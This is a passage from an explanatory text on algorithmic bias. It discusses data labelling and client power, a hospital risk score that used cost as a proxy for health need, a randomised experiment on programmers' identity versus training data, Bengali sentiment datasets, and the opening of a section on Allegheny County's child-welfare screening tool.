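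A model's bias can also enter the next dataset. Munir and colleagues describe how workers have shifted from writing labels to checking labels that a model suggests, and note that they tend to confirm plausible suggestions.

### Annotators, instructions and clients

A dataset's slant may come from the people who label it, the instructions they receive or the client who pays for the work. Santy and colleagues' correlations suggest that it comes from the annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly White, college-educated American women, Dynahate's were mostly White British women, and the labels in both datasets agreed well with the judgements of demographically similar volunteers. But clients, instruction writers and annotators from the same society tend to share assumptions, and a correlation can't separate their effects.

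Demographic traits explain little of how individual annotators label texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets in which many people had judged each text. No single trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels for the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. One reason may be that different parts of a person's identity matter for different texts. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to record which parts of their background had influenced each judgement of fairness, and found that the answers changed with the text, which a fixed list of traits for each worker would not capture.

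Instructions can override an annotator's own view. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) read 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients from three online platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. Many tasks defined hate speech by the characteristics that American law protects, which leaves out economic class. The instructions for one task told workers not to label as racist an image that Miceli and Posada considered plainly antisemitic. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, said that a client would not consider "kick the latinos out" hateful and would mark workers wrong if they labelled it that way. In such a task, "accuracy" means agreement with the client. Hiring more Latin American annotators would not bring their judgements into the dataset, because the client would reject them.

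Workers have strong reasons to comply. Some instructions warned that anyone who gave "low quality responses" would lose the pay and access to the task. The Venezuelan workers earned about 20 dollars a week on average, when the national minimum wage was worth about one dollar a month. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and a worker banned before then lost the money. At the Argentine company, most workers said they followed the client's opinion when they were unsure about an instruction.

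In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) argue from this evidence that the word "bias" hides the power of clients over workers. Research on "worker bias" assumes that a correct label exists, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that their own judgement damages the data. In their view, this blames the people with the least say and leaves out the managers and clients who decide what counts as correct. They give the example of Facebook's software, which in 2015 rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as not "real". More Indigenous names in the training data might have reduced the errors, but would not have settled whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all.

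The interviews are good evidence that clients have this power, though they can't show how many labels it changes. Workers also influence the data. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and outsourcing employees for *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a study of positionality in image data. They found that workers' own perspectives on identity shaped the images they collected and the labels they gave, and that social biases could result when the client's instructions did not address those perspectives. The two accounts are compatible if explicit instructions impose the client's view and workers apply their own where the instructions don't cover a case. A developer who wants to correct the labels then has to read the instructions and the rules for rejecting work, and also count the annotators in each group.

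### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest technical response is to publish every annotator's answer and train on the share of votes. Let q be the share of annotators who called a comment hateful, and p the probability that the model gives to "hateful". A standard training objective for such a model is:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

For a given q, the loss is smallest when p equals q. In the invented vote above, majority voting sets q to 0 for comment 2, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence that the comment is harmless. Using the actual share of votes, two out of five, would push it towards 0.4 instead. The site could then send such disputed comments to a human moderator.

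The share still depends on whom the site hired. With nine A annotators and one B, the same comment would have q = 0.1. An average can also hide different kinds of disagreement. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment about abortion laws was. Both groups had the same average, but the men's ratings were near the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

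Another approach is to model each annotator. The program receives the text together with information about a particular person, and predicts that person's answer. Wang and colleagues split each answer into three parts:

answer = baseline for the text + shift for the annotator's group + individual remainder

Researchers asked nine language models to predict whether annotators would find a text offensive, with and without a demographic profile. Even when the models reasoned explicitly about the profile, their balanced accuracy for individuals (the average of their accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive answers) barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.8 per cent. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all of a text's annotators, the squared error fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. The parts of people's judgements that their profiles don't explain largely cancel out in an average.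 If these parts are independent and have variance σ², the variance of their average over n people is σ²/n. Demographic profiles may therefore help to estimate what a population thinks, but they are little help in predicting what any one person in it thinks.

This method needs many answers per text. One of Wang and colleagues' datasets had 81 on average, but the hate-speech data in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) had about four, which may include none from a small minority. The method also depends on what the dataset's creators recorded about their annotators. In a list compiled for *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, an Indonesian dataset includes disability, religion and presidential vote. Another dataset, covering five English-speaking countries, includes only country, gender and ethnicity, so a model cannot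 learn from it how religious and secular annotators differ.

One shortcut is to tell a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this often made the model's offensiveness ratings less like that group's own. When they told instruction-trained models to answer as a Black annotator, the models' similarity to real Black annotators fell by 0.074. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost average, yet a prompt to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence. Wang and colleagues reported more favourable results, but these are averages across datasets and models, which could hide worse results for particular groups.

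### Deciding whose judgement counts

Even if a site could perfectly predict how every annotator would label a comment, it would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgement. Suppose all A readers find comment 2 harmless and all B readers find it hateful. If the site weights the groups by their share of users, nine to one, the comment scores 0.1 for hatefulness. If it weights them equally, the score is 0.5. If it counts only the people the insult targets, here the B readers, the score is 1. The data are identical in all three cases, but a removal threshold of 0.7, for example, would delete the comment only in the last.

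Weighting ratings by population treats every user alike, but a small group is then outvoted whenever it disagrees with a large one. Counting only the targets' ratings relies on the people who know the insult best, but lets them decide what everyone else may write. It also requires the site to decide who the target is. One comment in Santy and colleagues' study endorsed a claim, attributed to Iran's Supreme Court, that gender equality is a "Zionist plot". Among the few volunteers who rated it, Jewish participants called it hate speech, Muslim participants said it was not, and Christians were on average unsure. The comment also concerns women, whose ratings might have differed from those of all three groups.

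Santy and colleagues recommend against averaging such answers away. They say that not every language tool has to work for everyone, and they favour specialised datasets for particular languages and communities. A site could follow this advice by training a separate model for each community it serves, but it would still need to make a single decision about any comment that all the communities can see.

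## A hospital risk score: choosing cost as the measure of health need

Many American health systems use models trained to predict medical costs to help decide which patients should get extra care. In one widely used model, choosing cost as the target put Black patients at a disadvantage, even though people rarely disagree about the total on a medical bill and the model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced the bias to that choice. Developers usually keep such models secret, but the researchers had this model's inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' health records.

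### What the score was for

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme for people with complex illnesses. The programme provides dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, which are expensive, so places are limited. At the hospital in the study, the software scored every patient each year and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor a summary of their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the paper did not name the product. *A Tyranny of Algorithms*, in the trade publication ICD10monitor, identified it as Optum's Impact Pro.

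Ideally, a hospital would give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without it. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and developers used the next year's medical costs as a proxy for need.

Choosing cost was reasonable for several reasons. One aim of the programme was to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and insurers already hold detailed records of what they pay. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used models, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

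### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, using data from 2013 to 2015 on insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

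The team then simulated a score without this gap. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Those percentages are the share of places that go to Black patients, not a Black patient's chance of qualifying. The sample had about 100,000 yearly patient records, so the top 3 per cent is about 3,000 records. The swaps would raise the number of these belonging to Black patients from about 530 to 1,400. Black patients had 11,929 records in total, so roughly 12 per cent of Black patients would qualify in a given year, compared with 4 or 5 per cent under the original score. These figures are only a rough guide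 because the simulation counts a mild condition the same as a severe one.

### Why a check by race passes

The developers had left race out of the features, so the model did not use it directly. The score also did well on a common fairness metric, calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

average outcome (score R, Black) = average outcome (score R, White)

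Black and White patients with the same risk score had nearly the same costs, but not the same level of illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. A hospital offers a place to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. Ann can easily see specialists, and her insurer spends $3,000 a year on each of her conditions. Beth and Carol belong to a group that lives far from the hospital and finds it hard to take time off work, so their insurer spends only $2,000 per condition. The model predicts all three patients' costs perfectly.

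| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Beth | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |
| Carol | 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes |

Ann and Beth are equally ill, but only Ann gets a place. An auditor who measures the model's errors will find none in either group. An auditor who checks calibration will compare Ann with Carol, who has the same score, and see that their care costs the same. Neither auditor will notice the problem without looking at how ill the patients are.

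More generally, if insurers spend *a* dollars per condition in one group and *b* in the other, patients correctly predicted to cost R dollars have R/*a* conditions in the first group and R/*b* in the second. More accurate cost predictions can't remove that gap, because it comes from the difference in spending per condition.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The team suggest several likely reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments even when insured, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In one randomised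 trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

Mathematical debiasing would not have helped while cost remained the target. A training penalty on the calibration gap would have had little effect because the gap was already close to zero. Equalising flag rates would have made the bias worse. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold, so equal rates would have cut their share of flagged patients to about 12 per cent, although they were sicker than White patients.

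Adding data about each patient can also make a model worse at predicting need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that when a model predicts a proxy, an extra feature can improve its predictions of the proxy and worsen its predictions of the true outcome. This is certain to happen in models where the feature has a linear effect if, among people otherwise alike in the data, the feature rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Suppose two patients had the same medical bills last year, but one lives next to the hospital and the other two hours away. The distant patient is probably sicker, because people who rarely get to a hospital have to be more ill to run up the same bills. The nearby patient will probably cost more next year. A model that includes distance from the hospital will therefore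 predict their costs better and their needs worse.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models that differed only in their target, again leaving race out of the features. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest, among those the team had kept out of training.

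| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions selected almost twice as large a share of Black patients as the one that predicted total cost. A developer who compared the models on accuracy alone might have thought the choice unimportant, because all three were reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and many illnesses.

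Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target, an index that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the training process. The excess fell to 7,758:

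(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 0.84, or a reduction of 84 per cent

This is strong evidence that technical methods can correct a bias with social causes. The repair was ordinary retraining, with no special fairness algorithm. But no metric calculated on cost would have revealed the need for it, since cost records alone cannot show whether a group spends less because it is healthier or because it gets less care. The researchers, who included specialists in public health and emergency medicine, knew that insured patients can receive very different amounts of care, and they had the health records to check for this.

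The 84 per cent figure probably overstates the improvement in patients' care. It is based on chronic conditions, which are close to what the new index was meant to capture, and it comes from a test on existing data. The manufacturer had not yet used the new target in practice when the paper appeared. A single average can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) found such errors among smaller groups of patients in a synthetic version of the hospital's data.

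Software can now help compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents one such method, AEquity. It used 1,024 patient records, half from each racial group, to work out which of the same three targets would produce the least bias, but people still had to propose those targets.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have a long-established way to question the choice of a target. They call a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or intelligence, a construct. To study it, they have to choose something measurable to represent it. Construct validity is the degree to which that measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists tend to confuse constructs with their measures, and that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness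 come from a mismatch between the two.

"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects and uses the hospital score to illustrate several of them. The table treats predictive and hypothesis validity as one aspect, as some researchers do.

| Aspect | What to ask | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
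| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, since cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Only partly, since clinical measurements differ at equal scores |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different construct? | Yes, access to care, which differs by race |
| Predictive and hypothesis | Does it fit other facts related to the construct? | Less well for Black patients, who are sicker than their scores suggest |
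| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on places |

Checking a risk score against other measures is risky if they share the same flaw. A hospital that compared its score with rival products' scores might have been reassured, because those products also predicted cost. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about criminal-risk scores, several of which use arrests as a proxy for crime.

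They also treat the low Black share of selected patients, about 18 per cent, as a warning sign on its own. That is less convincing, because the Black share of the whole sample was even lower. The comparison of patients' health at equal scores is much better evidence. A measure of need can also be imperfect and still be more valid than cost.

### How teams settle on a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness*, by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes how a team can drift towards a convenient target. It draws on six months of fieldwork, for which one of them worked as a data scientist at an American e-commerce and media company in 2017. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads.

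The staff first agreed to define a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team had too little data to predict them. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. People in the business believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, and the models could barely separate those above 500 from those below. The company halted the project.

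Each target would have affected borrowers differently. A model of dealers' past decisions might have reproduced their prejudices, but it could have matched people with low scores to the dealers most willing to lend to them. A cut-off at 500 would have excluded those people, though it might have led dealers to consider borrowers they would normally have overlooked. Passi and Barocas did not see the staff debate these effects. The availability and price of data had far more influence on the choice of target.

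The hospital score involved similar substitutions, first of need for benefit and then of cost for need. The one failed project that Passi and Barocas describe can't show how often this happens, although they saw much the same on other projects at the company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a later study of how data scientists construct targets, calls their work the most detailed account so far of that process in practice.

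### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public count of how many American health systems still use cost-based scores to choose patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers of tools for finding the patients with the most serious needs often have only spending data. Milliman, another company that sells risk models, has said it is testing its own models for this bias. In *New healthcare payment models*, Crowley, Harner and colleagues (2025) report that economic pressure is leading insurers and governments to adopt payment systems based on actuarial risk. They argue that risk scores are not enough to guide the allocation of care.

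Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, also uses predicted spending, but to decide how much to pay private health plans for each member. Cost is a more natural target here, because the plans have to cover it. But if a group has received too little care in the past, a formula fitted to past spending will set payments for its members too low. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms built to correct this by meeting fairer spending targets for each racial and ethnic group. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025), a study found that changes to the formula could reduce disparities without disrupting the system.

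KFF, an American health-policy organisation, reports in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use a patient's race. That change would not have corrected the hospital score, which never used race.

Hospitals that buy these products now have to do much of the checking for bias. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing. He provides an equity checklist for health systems to use before buying a product and sample clauses for vendor contracts.

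*RISED* (2026) proposes a test that a hospital could run before using a model. The model's scores should rank patients in roughly the order of their clinical need, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70. The measure of need must come from outside the data used to build the model, be independent of the model's target, and make sense to a clinician. Blood tests would meet these conditions better than counts of diagnoses, because diagnosis codes were among the hospital score's inputs. If a hospital has no suitable measure, it should look for one before drawing a conclusion from the test. The accompanying software displays a warning if the tester uses the model's target as the measure of need.

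## Four hundred programmers: testing whether the builder's identity or the data causes bias

The developers of the hospital score predicted cost because that was standard practice, and they could have done so without prejudice. Public debate about biased software often puts more weight on who the developers are. Most programmers are men, and some ethnic groups are underrepresented among them, so they may build their own prejudices and blind spots into their code. Another explanation is that programmers of any background will produce a biased model if they train it on unrepresentative data. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared the two explanations in a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers.

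### The experiment

Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large university and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience. Each engineer wrote a program to predict adults' scores in a maths test from the biographical details people give on a job application. The data came from a survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 new people, making 8.2 million predictions in all.

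This task avoids some problems with hiring data. The labels are test results rather than managers' opinions, and they cover a sample of the whole population, including people no employer would have hired.

Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The control group received unrepresentative training data.
- The second group received representative data.
- The third group received the unrepresentative data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased.
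- The fourth group received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

In their registered plan for the experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the unrepresentative data a "dataset of convenience", containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. As an invented example, suppose half of all men and half of all women do well in the test, but the sample has 40 high-scoring and 10 low-scoring men, and 10 high-scoring and 40 low-scoring women. A model trained on this sample will learn that 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women do well.

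Reweighting can repair this sample. The standard formula gives a weight of 2.5 to each low-scoring man and high-scoring woman and 0.625 to everyone else, which brings both groups back to the true figure of 50 per cent. But the formula always makes the groups equal, so it would give a wrong answer if men and women in the population actually differed. To choose the right weights, a programmer needs information about the population that the sample doesn't contain.

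The researchers also varied the students' rewards within each group, randomly assigning each student one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and one of two rates of extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Because the researchers measured everyone's accuracy on a representative sample, an engineer who corrected the bias in the data could expect a better mark. The developers of the hospital score had no such incentive, since a model that predicted illness was worse at finding the most expensive patients.

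Cowgill and colleagues measured bias by comparing the predictions with people's real scores. They also gave each program pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, and compared the two predictions. A model that didn't use gender would pass this second test even if it predicted lower scores for people who worked part-time, so the comparison with real scores was also necessary.

### Data, effort and advice

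The training data mattered most. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and about a third of this benefit came from extra effort. They worked longer on their programs than engineers with unrepresentative data and responded more to the size of the reward, probably because an hour's work improves a model more when the data are good.

The effect of the reminder is easier to understand if one splits a model's error for a group into two parts:

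mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is used in its statistical sense of average error, and variance measures how widely individual errors scatter around that average. Suppose a model underestimates women's scores by an average of 5 points, and its errors have a standard deviation of 12 points. The mean squared error is 25 + 144 = 169. If the standard deviation falls to 10, the mean squared error drops to 125, but the model still underestimates women's scores by an average of 5 points.

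Reminding the programmers to watch out for bias made their models more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. A manager who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the reminder had removed the bias.

The technical guidance drew on research about weighting training examples and generating artificial examples of a rare class. Engineers who understood it reduced bias. But most engineers in that group did not follow the advice, and the resulting models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The engineers who managed to apply the guidance were not a random sample, so they may simply have been better programmers. Even so, a correction that works in theory may fail in a company whose staff don't know how to use it.

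### The engineers' identity

Seventy-one per cent of the engineers were men. About 52 per cent were East Asian, 28 per cent White, 15 per cent Indian and 5 per cent Black or Latino. They also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how strongly a person connects men with careers and women with family. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit bias wrote less biased code.

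This finding is weaker than the one about data. Researchers can assign a dataset at random but not a gender, and the women who take a machine-learning course may differ from the men in other ways. The experiment included only about 116 women and 20 Black or Latino engineers, spread over four groups. The 2020 summary gives no effect sizes, and the registered plan leaves the field for the smallest detectable effect blank. Men's and women's code might therefore differ by a modest amount that the experiment was too small to detect.

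Identity did make a difference to which mistakes the engineers made. Errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men's models were more likely to be wrong in the same way. This matters if a company averages the predictions of two models. If the errors of each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If two models each have a variance of σ² = 100 and their correlation is 0.8, their average has a variance of 90. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance of the average is 60. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging a man's model with a woman's improved performance for this reason.

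Averaging can't remove an error that both models share. If each underestimates women by 5 points, so will the average. The experiment therefore supports mixed teams more as a way to improve accuracy than as a way to reduce bias. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers created the "teams" afterwards by combining their predictions. In a real team, a member who noticed that the sample looked odd could tell the others, or they could talk her out of her concern. Stuart-Verner and Santos (2026) write that little is known about how a software team's diversity affects its decisions about fairness.

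The difference between shared errors and biased code is easy to miss. VentureBeat misinterpreted the experiment's findings and had to correct the headline and text of its report. The article's web address still contains the phrase "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias".

### Nineteen Bengali datasets

Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, looked for a link between developers' identity and bias in existing datasets. They collected 19 datasets for Bengali sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. They used each dataset to further train two language models: mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali. They then tested the 38 resulting models on sentences that differed in the gender, religion or nationality they mentioned or implied.

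Bangladeshis, for example, usually call water "pani", while Indian Bengalis call it "jol". One model gave the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" a positivity score of 0.98 with "pani" and 0.11 with "jol".

Sixty-one per cent of the models scored male identities higher and 24 per cent scored female identities higher. The split was the same for religion, with 61 per cent favouring Muslim identities and 24 per cent Hindu ones. For nationality, 50 per cent favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26 per cent Indian ones. Most of the datasets' developers whose background was known were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, but Das and colleagues found no significant link between the developers' demographics and the direction of the bias. The p-values, which give the probability of an association at least this strong if there were no link, were 0.77 for gender, 0.27 for religion and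 1.0 for nationality.

These tests had little chance of finding a link. Only 12 datasets had developers who answered the demographic survey, which left 24 models. The results for gender were:

| Direction of bias | Models from women's datasets | Models from men's datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Towards women | 2 | 4 |
| Towards men | 3 | 12 |
| Little or none | 1 | 2 |

Models trained on men's datasets favoured men 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on women's datasets, but there were too few models to distinguish this difference from chance. Even if four of the six models from women's datasets had favoured women and the other two had favoured men, the p-value would still have been about 0.12. The tests for religion and nationality were weaker still. None of the developers was Hindu, so the religion test compared Muslims with a single team of Muslims and agnostics.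 All the developers were Bangladeshi, so the nationality test had no comparison group.

The audit provides better evidence about the choice of starting model, which every developer has to make. With two of the datasets, the model built on mBERT favoured women and the one built on BanglaBERT favoured men. Das and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten samples of sentences. Of the 19 models built on mBERT, 17 each favoured the same gender in all ten, compared with 13 of those built on BanglaBERT.

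### Evidence from outside AI

Gender and religion are only rough guides to what people believe. Outside AI, social scientists have looked more directly at whether analysts' beliefs affect their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, were given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

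After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. The gap was 0.085, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Five decisions about method explained about two-thirds of the gap. These included whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by annual net migration, and whether to include every available country.

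An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Breznau co-wrote, found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. It compared teams while holding their decisions about method constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of ideology if ideology influences the results through those decisions.

Borjas and Breznau's result is now in dispute. Without the adjustments, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reports that the original coding of one variable effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the problem was the coding of disciplines. Adjusting for discipline leaves a team with no others to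 compare it with if it is the only one in its category. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that there was no coding error and no need to change their conclusions. They had already called their analysis exploratory, and only nine of the teams were anti-immigration. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can get very different answers from the same data, but weak evidence that their politics explains the differences.

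There is firmer evidence that expectations affect which mistakes people notice. For *There must be an error here!* (2025), Ferman and Finamor ran a randomised experiment with 1,036 applicants for research jobs and fellowships at the World Bank. The applicants read about six real trials in which tailoring lessons to pupils' level had improved their results, then analysed data from an invented trial of the same idea. In the data, 99 marked a missing test score. Applicants who treated it as a real score got a false result, which the researchers had randomly set to be either a clear benefit or a clear harm. The correct estimate was an effect of about zero.

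Applicants were almost 20 per cent more likely to catch the mistake when it produced the unexpected harm. Over 87 per cent of them had predicted a benefit of about the size found in the real trials. When nearly everybody in a field expects the same result, errors that support it are more likely to go unnoticed.

### What "researcher bias" can mean

The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues counts against "researcher bias" in the sense of a programmer's gender or ethnicity passing directly into the code, at least as a large effect. But they had fixed the task in advance, so the engineers did not decide whether to predict maths scores, or whether a maths score is a fair measure of how well somebody would do a job. In the hospital case, the choice of what to predict put Black patients at a disadvantage.

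Comparing builders with one another can't detect bias that comes from choices nearly all of them share. If every developer predicts cost, Black and White developers will build equally biased models, so the correlation between identity and bias will be zero. Finding this bias requires comparing prediction targets instead of developers, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

A builder's background may still matter because of what it teaches them. An Indian engineer would probably know that "presstitute" is an insult, but the programmers had little chance to use such knowledge when predicting maths scores from a ready-made dataset. Expectations may matter too. A developer who assumes that all insured patients get the care they need has little reason to check anything beyond a cost model's accuracy.

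## The Allegheny child-welfare score: technical settings that act as policy

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, developers' choices that look purely technical, such as how to turn a probability into a score out of 20, affect which families the government investigates for child neglect. The county, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It has also given outside researchers its data, so there is unusually good evidence about what the tool's settings do.

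### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse. They can choose whether to investigate reports of other risks, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which make up about four-fifths of the reports in Allegheny County. The tool scores only these reports. Call screeners then decide whether to "screen in" a report (open an investigation) or "screen out" the report (take no further action).

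In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how it screens reports. The screener writes down the allegation, lists the people in the household, and checks their names against a county database that includes records from jails, juvenile probation, public benefits and mental-health services. The tool uses these records to estimate the probability that a judge will order each child's removal from home within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built the first version, using nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. The team included the American researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

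That version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The developers later dropped this target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is still a proxy, like cost in the hospital score, because it records what officials did. Yet the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

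The tool converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20 and keeps only the highest score in the household. That score and the children's ages determine what the screener sees.

| Highest score | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
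| Any other combination | | The score | None |

A supervisor can override either default. The county says investigators never see the score, so it can't influence whether they recommend taking a child into care. But in the ABA Journal article *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer for two disabled parents says a caseworker told them "the machine" had labelled them high-risk.

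### Three settings the county could have chosen differently

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool. The auditors had the model's internal weights, data very close to its training data, and three months of real scores from 2021. The county had moved to a newer version by the time they published, but to their knowledge several design decisions still applied.

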